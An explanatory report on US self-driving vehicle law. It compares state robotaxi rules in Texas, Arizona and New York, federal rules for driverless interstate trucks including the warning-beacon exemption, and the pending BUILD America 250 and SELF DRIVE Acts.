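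Arizona also treats the engaged ADS as the driver under traffic law. The statute deems the system to "satisfy electronically all physical acts" that the law requires of a driver. Whoever submitted the statement may receive the ticket.

The Arizona Legislature adopted these rules in 2021 and revised other laws that assumed a human driver. It exempted cars that no human can operate from the state's requirements for mirrors, wipers and windshields, about five years before NHTSA proposed dropping the federal wiper standard for such cars. It also provided that if a child in a driverless car is not wearing a seat belt, the parent, guardian or other adult riding along may get the ticket.

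Under the section reproduced in Justia's *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025), Arizona's transportation department can suspend a car's registration for safety reasons only if it finds that the car is "not in safe mechanical condition" and endangers people on the highway. A car that drives past a stopped school bus because of bad software may be in perfect mechanical condition, so the department might not have the power to suspend its registration. The department could reply that the same section calls for companies to describe "adjustments made to the automated driving system," which would make little sense if software did not count. The 2025 Texas law follows this section closely but uses "operational" in place of "mechanical," so it largely avoids the problem.

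Arizona's procedure also starts with a notice and a chance to correct the fault. The department must lift a suspension once the company certifies that it has fixed the fault. This rule is generous to a company like Waymo, which has announced fixes that turned out to be incomplete.

Arizona cities may not impose any tax, fee or other requirement on driverless vehicles or their operators. The one exception, according to FindLaw's *Autonomous vehicles; fees prohibited; exceptions; enforcement* (2025), is that public airports may charge reasonable fees and choose where the cars pick people up.

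### New York: a driver in the seat

The New York State Senate's *Control of steering mechanism* requires a person operating a moving vehicle to keep at least one hand, or a prosthetic device, on the steering mechanism. Unlike Texas and Arizona, New York has no provision that makes software the operator. Since 2017 it has allowed companies to test automated vehicles, but only with a licensed driver in the driver's seat and $5 million of insurance, according to Mass Transit's *Governor Cuomo Announces Autonomous Vehicle Testing to Begin in New York State*.

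In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a limited pilot of commercial robotaxis outside New York City. According to the New York State budget memorandum, the pilot would have started a year after enactment and expired on April 1, 2028, so it would have lasted only a year even if the legislature had passed it at the start of April 2026. The head of the state's motor vehicle department would have approved or rejected each company, and applicants would have needed to show local support. In *Autonomous Vehicle Authorization* (2026), several organizations wanted the law to define that support as a formal resolution by the local council or board, so that the state could not decide for itself what counted.

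Hochul withdrew the proposal on February 19. A spokesperson said "the support was not there," according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *S. 9008--C* (2026), the amended budget bill, extended the testing program to April 2028 and left out the pilot.

*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's exclusion from the city to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions. That explanation fits the city better than it fits Hochul's plan, which left the city out. Opponents may still have seen a pilot in Buffalo or Rochester as a first step toward Manhattan.

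Waymo is still seeking a state law in New York, where a group it backs began campaigning for one in September 2026. The group's prominent supporters include a former head of the state's motor vehicle department (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). Waymo and Uber spent more than $15 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of the year. But that total includes $12.7 million reported by an Uber-backed group campaigning on car insurance, so it is a poor measure of lobbying over robotaxis (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*).

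New York City requires more evidence than any of the three states. Its transportation department adopted a permit rule in 2021 after a company began testing there without any say from the city. Under the NYC DOT's *Notice of Adoption*, a developer must certify that its test cars will operate more safely than a human driver, and must document the cars' past crashes and performance on similar streets. The developer must then complete a supervised demonstration in each area where it wants to test. It must report crashes within four hours and regularly submit data on mileage, traffic violations and instances when the test driver took over. The city can suspend a permit immediately for a safety violation and must offer a hearing within two business days.

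The certification covers the car and its test driver together, so it does not show that the ADS would be safer than a human when driving alone. Still, the city requires a demonstration for cars with a trained driver in the seat, which Texas and Arizona do not require even for cars with nobody inside.

| | Texas | Arizona | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the driver? | The ADS | The ADS | A licensed human |
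| What must a company file? | Application to the state, plus a plan for emergency crews | Written statement and a police plan | State test application; a separate one in New York City |
| What evidence of safe driving? | The company's own statement | The company's own statement | State: a report on the tests. City: crash history, data and a supervised demonstration |
| Who may suspend? | Texas DMV, after time to correct | Transportation department, after time to correct | New York City, for its own permits, at once if safety is involved |
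| Who gets a traffic ticket? | Authorization holder or owner | Whoever submitted the statement | No special rule, so ordinarily the human driver |
| What may cities do? | Enforce traffic law but not regulate | Enforce traffic law but not regulate; airports may charge fees | New York City runs its own test permits |

State bans on local rules matter most where city politicians are skeptical. In 2025, for example, members of Boston's city council proposed requiring a human safety operator in every automated vehicle. Texas and Arizona law would void such an ordinance.

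### Waymo's first paid ride in each state

If Waymo had never operated in Texas, Arizona or New York and wanted to charge for a ride there with nobody in the driver's seat, it would not need a federal exemption for its current cars.

In Texas, Waymo would register and insure the cars, send its emergency plan to the Department of Public Safety, and apply to the Texas DMV. Texas also treats a company that offers driverless rides through an app as a "transportation network company," the legal category for Uber and Lyft. Waymo would therefore need a permit from a second agency, the Department of Licensing and Regulation, unless it supplied its cars to a company that already had that permit. The legislature exempted driverless cars from the rule that ride-hailing vehicles must have four doors, which suits a two-seater such as Tesla's Cybercab.

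In Arizona, Waymo would submit its two documents and would not have to wait for approval. The Arizona Legislature's *On-demand autonomous vehicle networks* places robotaxi services under the state's ride-hailing law, except for provisions that make sense only for human drivers. That law requires the company to get a state permit before it carries paying passengers, but Arizona does not check how the car drives beforehand.

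Waymo could not lawfully offer the ride in New York, and no filing would have changed that. It could test with a trained driver in the seat under a state permit and, in New York City, a city permit. NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* says that anyone using automated vehicles for hire also needs a license from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission. Waymo's city permit, which ran to March 31, 2026, covered eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn.

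### How many state laws are there?

The National Conference of State Legislatures found that lawmakers in 33 states introduced bills on autonomous vehicles in 2017, and that 29 states and the District of Columbia had enacted legislation by February 2020. These counts are old, but they show why totals are hard to interpret. New York was among the 29 because it had a testing law. Arizona was not, although driverless cars were already on its roads, because it regulated them through executive orders until 2021.

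Counts of state laws also differ because some tally states and others tally statutes. Texas is one state with one set of rules, but it passed separate acts in 2017, 2021 and 2025. New York's testing law expires every few years, so each extension can count as another enactment even though nothing changes for the companies. A count of bills is higher, since most bills fail and the two chambers often introduce the same text. Some lists also include laws on delivery robots or on trucks that follow each other closely in platoons.

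A count of states that allow paid rides without a driver would be more useful to a robotaxi company than a count of enacted laws, because it would separate Texas and Arizona, which allow such rides, from New York.

### Does the variety block robotaxis?

Companies and federal officials often complain of a "patchwork" of state laws. The word covers several problems that would need different remedies.

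New York bans driverless service, which keeps Waymo out of the country's largest city. The obstacle is the ban itself, not its difference from Arizona's law, because Waymo still couldn't run a driverless car in Manhattan if the other 49 states adopted identical statutes.

Texas and Arizona differ mostly in paperwork. A car that meets the Texas conditions should be able to meet Arizona's too, and a company could adapt much of the same emergency plan for both. The extra paperwork costs money, which is a greater burden for a start-up than for Alphabet, and California's separate permits cost even more. Yet Waymo went from 10 cities in June 2026, by Popa's count, to 14 in September without any national law. This shows that a company can expand quickly under different state rules, though it doesn't prove that the paperwork is harmless, since companies go first to the places that are easiest to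 enter.

A real conflict arises when a car that is lawful in one state would have to be physically different in another. One New York State Senate bill comes close to creating one, because it would require driverless cars to have two kinds of sensor besides cameras. Waymo's cars, which also use lidar and radar, could probably comply, but Tesla's camera-based cars could not. A company could still build one car for every state, because Texas and Arizona do not forbid extra sensors, but it would have to meet the strictest state's rule. The bill is still a proposal, and the Texas and Arizona statutes create no such conflict.

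Robotaxis also avoid many conflicts because they operate within one metropolitan area, so a company can program its software for local traffic law without adjusting it for other places. Trucks that cross state lines face more conflicts because they must follow the traffic law of each state they enter.

Outright bans block robotaxis and paperwork slows them down, but the general claim that differing rules block them is weak. Conflicting design rules could become a serious problem, but so far they are mostly a prediction.

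There is also a case for letting states differ, since they can try different rules and copy what works. A Goldwater Institute paper submitted to Minnesota lawmakers urged other states to adopt the "Arizona Model." States have borrowed from one another. Texas and Arizona share a suspension procedure, and a May 2026 New York State Senate bill repeats Arizona's phrase about satisfying physical acts electronically. A 2023 New York State Senate bill listed four items for an emergency plan, and Texas enacted nearly the same list two years later.

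However, the same companies lobby in many states and can supply the same draft to each, so shared wording does not prove that legislators studied the results. The Goldwater paper cites 42,514 deaths on American roads in 2022. That is a good reason to want safer cars, but it is not evidence that Arizona's two filings make driverless cars safe.

Other states need to know how the cars have performed in Arizona and Texas to learn from them, but neither state's statute requires companies to report mileage, near misses or blocked ambulances to the state. California collects more of this information, and New York City collects some of it from tests. The states that have made entry easiest therefore collect the least evidence that others could use, and they depend on Waymo's own figures and federal crash reports.

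## Driverless trucks that cross state lines

A long-haul truck is subject to the laws of each state it crosses, and its operator must also follow the rules of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking.

A driverless truck carrying furniture from Dallas to Los Angeles through New Mexico and Arizona would travel about 1,400 miles. At an average of 60 miles per hour, the drive would take a little over 23 hours. FMCSA rules let a human drive for at most 11 hours before taking ten hours off, so a person driving alone would need about 44 hours. An ADS doesn't need sleep, which is much of its appeal to freight companies.

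Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, had 109 heavy trucks in spring 2026 and expected to have more than 200 with Level 4 systems by the end of the year, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). Its rival Kodiak has an agreement for 75 trucks and is preparing to launch its own driverless trucks on highways, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026).

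### From Dallas to Los Angeles

Several federal rules apply throughout the trip. The truck must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which developers can do by fitting their systems to ordinary tractors with steering wheels and pedals. NHTSA can investigate the automated driving system for defects. The trucking company must register with the FMCSA, carry insurance, and inspect and maintain the truck.

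Much of the FMCSA's rulebook concerns drivers, including their licenses, health, drug tests and hours. In 2018 the Department of Transportation took the position that these rules do not apply to a truck with no human driver. The FMCSA has been working on replacements ever since. *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the agency planned to publish a proposed rule in August 2026 but had not done so when the department released its national strategy for automated vehicles on September 3. The strategy gives no new date.

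In Texas, a driverless trucking company needs the same state authorization as a robotaxi company, because the 2025 law covers goods as well as passengers. New Mexico passed a law on automated vehicles in 2021. Trucks entering the state stop at a port of entry, where officers check their weight, papers and condition, but a driverless truck has nobody aboard to hand over the papers. Kodiak is working on this problem with PrePass, whose service lets trucks bypass weigh stations. Their system will let officers verify a truck's inspection electronically and decide whether it has to stop, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *PrePass, Kodiak Connect Driverless Trucks to Roadside Enforcement* (2026).

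Arizona requires the company to submit its two documents, the police plan and the written statement, and does not make it wait for approval.

California is the hardest of the four states to enter. Until April 2026, its DMV would not issue automated-vehicle permits for anything weighing 10,001 pounds or more, even for tests with a driver. The new rules open the permits to heavy vehicles, but a developer must still test with a driver, then without one, before deployment. The DMV's 2025 draft called for 500,000 test miles at each stage, ten times its figure for light vehicles. A small company would need a long time to cover that distance, but 34 Aurora trucks drove more than 500,000 miles in three months. Robotaxi companies also need a permit from California's Public Utilities Commission, but freight companies do not, because the commission's program covers only passenger service.

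A developer without a California permit for driverless operation could send the truck as far as Ehrenberg, the last Arizona town on Interstate 10. A licensed driver could board there and drive the remaining 220 miles or so by hand. Under California's rules, the company would then need a driver waiting at the state line and about four hours of that driver's time.

Even with every permit, a driverless truck has to change how it drives when it crosses a state line. California limits large trucks to 55 miles per hour, far below the posted limit on parts of the same interstate in Texas. Human truckers routinely adjust to such differences, and an automated driving system can too if its developer has programmed each state's traffic code correctly.

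### Federal statutes that limit state trucking rules

Unlike NHTSA, the FMCSA can review a state's rule on the safety of commercial vehicles under section 31141 of title 49 and decide that the state may not enforce it. If the rule is stricter than the federal one or adds to it, the agency must find at least one of the three faults that Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* lists: the rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal regulation, or puts an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. Trucking companies can ask the agency to act, but they can't use section 31141 to sue the state themselves.

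The main precedent for federal override of state trucking rules concerns California's meal and rest breaks. California generally requires employers to give workers a 30-minute meal break in shifts longer than five hours, and ten minutes of rest for every four hours of work. In 2008 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused to override these rules for truckers because it considered them general employment rules rather than truck safety rules. It reversed itself in December 2018 at the request of trucking groups, reasoning that a state rule concerns truck safety if it covers an area that federal safety regulations already address. Those regulations addressed drivers' hours in detail. The agency then found that California's rules had no safety benefit beyond that of the federal regulations, were incompatible with them, and unreasonably burdened interstate commerce.

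The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision in 2021. It deferred to the agency's reading of the statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024, so a court would now decide for itself what section 31141 means.

The FMCSA would have more trouble using this precedent against California's truck permits. It could compare the meal breaks with detailed federal rules, but it has no rules on how an ADS must drive or what testing it needs. It would also have to show that road testing has no safety benefit, or that the requirement is incompatible with federal rules or too great a burden on commerce. The department does not seem eager to try. Lockridge reports that in its September strategy, the department promises to encourage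 consistent state rules rather than preempt the states' traditional authority over the rules of the road.

Trucking companies can sue under a different statute, section 14501(c) of title 49. Congress passed it in 1994, after deregulating most interstate trucking, to stop states from regulating trucking as a business. It bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of a company that carries goods. A requirement to put a driver in every truck would raise prices and might change where and when trucks run, so it probably falls within those words.

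But section 14501(c) preserves the states' authority to regulate the safety of motor vehicles. In *City of Columbus v. Ours Garage* (2002), the Supreme Court explained that this exception covers rules that genuinely respond to safety concerns. California's permits seem likely to pass that test because they depend on how the trucks perform. A law that required a driver in order to save truckers' jobs would be much harder to defend. Most such laws would be meant to protect both safety and jobs, and the state would emphasize safety in court.

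### When state rules burden interstate commerce

A trucking company can also rely on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long read the clause to also limit state laws, even when Congress has passed no statute on the subject. A state may not discriminate against other states' businesses, and a law that treats all businesses alike is occasionally invalid because it burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

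In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards behind the rear wheels. At least 45 other states accepted straight mudflaps, and Arkansas required them, so a trailer could not legally travel in both Illinois and Arkansas without a change of guards, which took two to four hours. Illinois argued that curved guards were safer, but the trial court found that they had no advantage and could overheat the brakes.

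In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against an Iowa law that barred most 65-foot double trailers, which other states in the region allowed. No single opinion had a majority. Under the law, Consolidated had to use shorter trucks, uncouple the trailers at the border and haul them through Iowa separately, or drive around the state. Trial evidence showed that the long doubles were about as safe as the 55-foot single trailers Iowa allowed. The law also probably led to more crashes, because sending freight around the state or in more trucks meant driving more miles.

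*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court upheld the ban. It rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if it controls business elsewhere in practice, and several justices doubted that judges could weigh animal welfare against farmers' costs. But the Court acknowledged that it had struck down even-handed state laws in a small group of older cases about trucks and trains, including *Bibb*, so trucking companies still have a better argument than the pork producers did.

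For driverless trucks, the closest match to *Bibb* would be conflicting equipment rules, such as one state requiring a roof-mounted sensor that another prohibits. The four states on the Dallas route have no such conflict. A rule requiring a driver in the cab is more like the one in *Kassel*, since a company can comply by changing its operation at the border or by avoiding the state.

Iowa lost largely because the trucks it banned had a long record of safe operation. Driverless trucks don't have that record yet. Large trucks in the United States are involved in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the half million miles Aurora reported for three months are far too few to establish a fatal crash rate. A state that wants more evidence before it allows trucks without drivers has a reasonable case today. That case will weaken if the trucks run safely for years in Texas and Arizona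 while another state still bans them.

### The dispute over warning triangles

When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than a normal traffic stop, the driver must turn on the hazard flashers and set out three reflective triangles, or flares, within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the triangles go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. A truck with nobody aboard can't set them out, and the rule contained no exception for driverless trucks.

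Developers proposed flashing amber lights mounted high on the cab instead. It took them more than three years to get long-term permission.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Waymo, which was then developing trucks, and Aurora apply for an exemption |
| December 2024 | The FMCSA denies it |
| Early 2025 | Aurora sues the agency |
| October 2025 | The FMCSA grants a three-month waiver, and Aurora drops its suit |
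| January, April and July 2026 | The FMCSA reissues the waiver |
| April 2026 | The FMCSA seeks comment on Aurora's request for a five-year exemption |
| October 2026 | The FMCSA grants the exemption, to October 7, 2031 |

The law allows an exemption only if it would probably achieve at least the same level of safety as the rule. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes two studies that Waymo and Aurora submitted. For Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track. Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded. Both companies concluded that the beacon lights worked at least as well as triangles.

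The FMCSA found several weaknesses in this evidence. Aurora had tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes in total. Slightly more drivers responded to beacons than to triangles overall, but fewer did so in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. Neither study measured how drivers responded to a stopped truck with no warning device, so some drivers may have reacted to the truck itself. People, not an ADS, had switched on the lights in both studies.

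The agency was particularly concerned about curves and hills. With a standard 53-foot trailer, a triangle 200 feet behind the truck is about 260 feet closer to approaching traffic than lights on the cab are. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in about two and a half seconds. The extra distance could matter a great deal if the truck has stopped just beyond a bend, where the rule requires the driver to place a triangle farther back so that traffic sees it sooner. It makes little difference on a straight road at night, because drivers can see a bright light from much farther away.

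In the Waymo study's daytime runs, nine of 12 drivers detected and recognized the truck with beacons after a curve, while all 12 did so with triangles. The agency called the beacon result significantly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the two devices were equally good. However, the applicants had to show that beacons were as safe as triangles, and the test was too small to show that.

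The agency also objected to the breadth of the request. Waymo and Aurora wanted permission for every similar company in the country, and for "any configuration of similar effectiveness." The agency said this would exempt unspecified companies that used unspecified equipment. It invited a narrower application with better-defined lights.

Aurora went to court instead, but the case ended without a ruling on the denial. Aurora's *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) announced on October 9 that the company had federal approval to use the lights, and Covington reports that Aurora voluntarily dismissed the suit that month. Accounts that date the waiver to January 2026 describe its first renewal.

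The terms in FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) addressed some of the agency's earlier objections. The beacons had to be at least 100 inches above the ground, meet a brightness standard and have backup power. The trucks had to operate mainly on interstates and could not carry hazardous materials, pull double trailers or haul tanks. Companies had to report any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been on. Yet any company with Level 4 trucks could use the waiver if it certified that it would comply, and Kodiak also signed up. The waiver therefore kept the industry-wide scope that the agency had criticized ten months earlier.

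Unlike an exemption, a waiver does not require a public comment period, but the statute limits each waiver to three months and to unique events. The FMCSA issued four consecutive waivers covering a full year of routine freight service, which is hard to reconcile with those limits.

While a waiver is in effect, no state may enforce a conflicting rule against a company operating under it in interstate commerce. The same statute protects exemptions in this way. New Mexico therefore can't fine Aurora for failing to set out warning triangles on an interstate trip. California can still require its driverless permit, because a company can hold the permit and use the beacons at the same time.

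When Aurora asked for five years, it submitted the same two studies from 2022, plus its experience under the first waiver. According to the FMCSA, its 34 trucks had used the beacons for nearly ten hours in total, with no malfunctions and no collisions while stopped. This is good evidence that the lights turn on and keep working, but collisions with stopped trucks are rare, so ten hours without one is weak evidence that other drivers see the beacons as early as they would see triangles.

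The agency granted the exemption anyway. It considered Aurora's studies and data sufficient when combined with the new conditions, according to Cruz (2026) in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. The lights must now come on within five minutes rather than ten, and companies must report every year. Other operators of Level 4 trucks can use the exemption if they notify the agency and show that they meet the terms. The exemption covers each truck only within its validated operational design domain and does not authorize driverless travel in general.

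The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, had objected that the evidence covered too few kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. Other groups worried that curves, hills and trailers could block the view of the lights. The FMCSA had made nearly the same points in 2024. The tighter equipment rules address the agency's complaint that the lights were undefined, but they do not make the lights visible around a bend.

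The agency's best argument is that setting out triangles is also dangerous, because someone has to walk along a highway to do it. This is a strong reason to let ordinary truckers use beacons, as Aurora suggested. It is a weaker reason to let driverless trucks use them, because those trucks have nobody aboard to put at risk. A fair comparison would weigh the danger to a worker sent to place triangles against the danger to motorists who see the warning too late, but none of the evidence measured both.

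### The BUILD America 250 Act

The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make beacons a legal warning device for all commercial trucks. It would also create the first federal framework for driverless trucks and buses. These provisions are a small part of the bill, which would provide $580 billion over five years for roads and transit. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the bill on May 22, 2026, by 62 votes to 2.

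The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a performance standard for commercial vehicles with automated driving. To meet it, a manufacturer would prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The manufacturer would describe the hardware, software, operational design domain and cybersecurity plan, then self-certify that the vehicle met the standard.

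This differs from the FMVSS, which set tests that any laboratory can repeat. A safety case can cover situations that no standard test could, and a manufacturer can revise it as the software changes. But two companies could use quite different evidence, and Sidley points out that regulators would have to work out how to judge whether a case is good enough. Since manufacturers would certify themselves, the department might not examine a weak case until after a crash.

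Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe the main operating rules:

- Companies would have to report incidents under a permanent version of NHTSA's Standing General Order.
- A human operator would have to be aboard any vehicle that mainly carries children, such as a school bus, or that carries hazardous materials requiring warning placards.
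- Remote drivers and assistants would need commercial licenses and would have to work in the United States. Time they spent monitoring a truck would count as driving time under the limits on hours.
- A committee that included labor, industry, police and safety groups would recommend further rules, such as how many trucks one remote worker may handle.

For Level 4 and 5 vehicles, the manufacturer would also take on a driver's legal duties while the automated driving system (ADS) is driving. An injured motorist would then have a clearer defendant than under laws that simply call the ADS the driver.

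Sidley questions the ban on driverless school buses and hazardous loads, because requiring a human driver could keep a safer vehicle off the road if the manufacturer has already proved that its vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one. That argument covers only driving, and drivers have other safety duties. A school bus driver also gets children out of a burning bus, and a tanker driver can tell firefighters what is in the tank. According to Lockridge, the department is already reviewing how shipping papers and emergency information would work with nobody aboard, so the ban on hazardous loads may become unnecessary sooner than the one on school buses.

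The bill mostly clarifies that section 31141 applies to automated trucks, so it would do less to override state law than its supporters sometimes suggest. Peters and colleagues describe a shift from a patchwork of state rules to a cohesive federal framework, but the FMCSA would still have to review state rules and find one of the three faults before it could block them. Sidley expects states to keep considerable freedom. The new safety standard might matter more than the clarification, because it would give the agency a federal rule to compare with California's testing requirements.

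Covington reports that industry has largely supported the bill. The bill does not cover ordinary robotaxis, which fall under a different House committee and a separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act.

Neither chamber had passed the BUILD America 250 Act as of early December 2026, although the headline on Peters and colleagues' article suggests otherwise. In July the committee's chairman, Sam Graves, said the full House would not consider it until September (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). The existing highway law was due to expire on September 30, but Congress extended it to December 11, which postponed the argument over how to pay for a new law until after the midterm elections (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*).

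Some members still wanted to pass the bill in late November, when *The federal highway authority behind south valley road work lapses Dec. 11* (South Valley Ledger, 2026) reported on a Utah congressman's campaign for it. But this Congress ends in early January, and any bill not enacted by then expires. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) reported that the likely Democratic leader of the House committee wanted to use the current bill as the starting point for a new one in 2027. The trucking provisions could return in the new bill, since they had bipartisan support.

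The December deadline matters more for road builders than for driverless trucks, because the FMCSA's safety rules, Aurora's exemption and the agency's power to review state laws do not expire with the highway programs.

### Labor's objections and the industry's replies

More than two million people in the United States drive heavy trucks for a living. Their unions oppose driverless trucks, citing safety and jobs. In California, the Teamsters backed two bills that would have required a trained human in heavy automated vehicles. The legislature passed both, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one in 2023 and the other in 2024. Teamsters California sued the DMV in August 2026, after the department opened its permits to heavy trucks, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026).

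The industry replies that driverless trucks will save lives and relieve a shortage of drivers. An automated driving system does not get tired, drunk or distracted, which matters on long night trips, but the industry has not yet driven enough miles to show that its trucks cause fewer deaths. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association disputes the shortage and has long argued that large companies have trouble keeping drivers because of poor pay and conditions. If the association is right, higher wages would also solve the problem.

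Even if driverless trucks prove safer, some drivers will lose their jobs or earn less. Long highway trips are the easiest work to automate, while loading docks and city streets will need people for longer. The Dallas truck might still need a local driver at each end of its 1,400-mile trip. Those drivers could sleep at home, but their jobs would replace only part of the work lost.

The BUILD America 250 Act would address some of these objections. Its requirements for remote staff would keep some of the new jobs in the country and reserve them for licensed drivers, and it would pay for retraining. It would not impose the requirement the Teamsters sought in California, that an ordinary freight truck have a driver on board.

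A state could still pass such a requirement, but unions would have to be careful how they argued for it, because speeches about saving jobs would help trucking companies challenge the law. Evidence that driverless trucks stop in dangerous places or mishandle construction zones would help the state defend it as a safety rule under section 14501(c).

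## The SELF DRIVE Act and the argument for one national law

The BUILD America 250 Act leaves robotaxis to a separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390). Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on February 5, 2026. Manufacturers would have to develop a safety case for each automated driving system, and states could no longer ban the sale of vehicles that have one. A House subcommittee approved the bill by one vote, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

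### Bills that failed

Latta and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, introduced similar bills in 2017, 2020 and 2021, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The 2017 bill, also called the SELF DRIVE Act, came closest to becoming law. The House passed it that September by voice vote. A month later the Senate Commerce Committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, but the full Senate never voted on it.

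Both bills would have raised the cap on exempt vehicles in stages, from 2,500 a year per manufacturer to 100,000 in the House version and 80,000 in the Senate version. They would also have blocked many state rules on the design and performance of driverless cars before NHTSA had written its own. Several Democratic senators objected to that, and trial lawyers wanted a guarantee that injured passengers could go to court instead of arbitration. The AV START Act expired with that Congress, and the 2021 bill never got out of committee.

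### The safety case

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid a manufacturer to sell an ADS, or a vehicle equipped with one, without a safety case. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury." It would describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the hazard analysis, and the criteria the company used to decide that the system was good enough.

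The manufacturer would also have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies. An ADS must recognize the limits of its operational design domain, respond appropriately to pedestrians and cyclists, detect and respond to emergency vehicles and school buses, and be able to obey state and local traffic laws. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop when it can't continue.

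The list covers many of the failures seen in Austin and San Francisco, but it sets no minimum scores. One company might accept an ADS that stops properly for 99 of 100 simulated school buses, while another requires 999 of 1,000. If each fleet met 10,000 stopped buses in a school year and performed as it had in simulation, the first would pass about 100 of them illegally and the second about 10. Both companies could write a complete safety case, and NHTSA would have to argue afterward that the first company's risk was unreasonable.

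Congress can write duties that are easier to test than this. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes Representative Mullin's emergency-response bill, which would require companies to answer a hotline within 30 seconds and obey an order to avoid an area within two minutes.

The SELF DRIVE Act would give NHTSA until September 30, 2027, to issue a safety standard requiring a safety case for each version of an ADS. If NHTSA missed that deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to two committees. The standard would be unusual for an FMVSS because a company would comply by completing a document. The agency could choose to set "objective content requirements" for that document and to write standards that define or change the competencies. Within four years of enactment, it would have to send Congress recommendations for any further standards.

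The draft bill requires manufacturers to give NHTSA their safety cases only when the agency asks, although Smart Cities Dive described it as requiring them to submit the cases. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected to the request-only rule at a January hearing. NHTSA could solve the problem by asking every company for its case on the first day, but it would have to keep asking because companies update their software often. The bill doesn't define "version," so it is unclear whether a release like Waymo's August 2025 update, which caused the school bus violations, would need a new safety case.

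The introduced bill also has a numbering mistake. It requires the safety case to address the competencies in paragraph (5), but they are in paragraph (4); paragraph (5) covers the report to Congress. A court would probably see what Congress meant. The mistake seems to be left over from a discussion draft that the House committee considered in January, which listed the competencies in paragraph (5). Some descriptions of the bill rely on that draft, which differed from the introduced bill in several ways.

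| | January draft | Introduced bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the safety case must show | The system "meets the needs for motor vehicle safety" | The system poses no unreasonable risk |
| Safety management and monitoring after launch | Optional parts of the safety case | Not mentioned |
| Legal driver while the ADS is engaged | The ADS, in bracketed text | Not stated |
| Deadline for reporting a serious crash | 20 days after the crash or 7 after notice, whichever is later | 30 days or 10, whichever is later |
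| List of powers that states keep | None | Traffic law, registration, insurance and others |
| Cap on exempt vehicles | No change | No change |

### Crash data

For vehicles with an ADS, the bill would replace the Standing General Order with a national data repository. Manufacturers would report crashes that involved a death, an injury requiring transport to a hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

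They would also report their mileage every quarter. This would be an improvement because NHTSA could calculate a crash rate for Avride, for instance, which it can't do from crash reports alone. But the mileage reports would end after five years, and the bill as introduced dropped a clause from the draft that would have let NHTSA extend them for two more years.

The bill would give companies at least 30 days to submit a written crash report. NHTSA was entitled to a written account of the Cruise crash within a day. Companies would not have to report blocked ambulances or stalled cars, since neither is a crash. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked at the January hearing for data on unexpected stops, citing the San Francisco blackout.

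### Pedals and exemption caps

The bill would let companies build and sell any number of cars without manual controls. If a car designed to be driven only by an ADS gave passengers a way to tell the ADS to stop safely and let them get out once it had, no FMVSS could require controls or equipment "intended only to support a human driver." That would settle whether future Cybercabs need brake pedals. Zoox might still need an exemption for part of its design, because standards on window glass and crash protection also protect passengers.

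The proposal to raise the 2,500-vehicle cap on Part 555 exemptions is in the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), not in the SELF DRIVE Act or the January draft. The two bills are easy to confuse because the same subcommittee took them up on the same day. A staff memo, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup* (2026), lists the exemption reforms under H.R. 7389.

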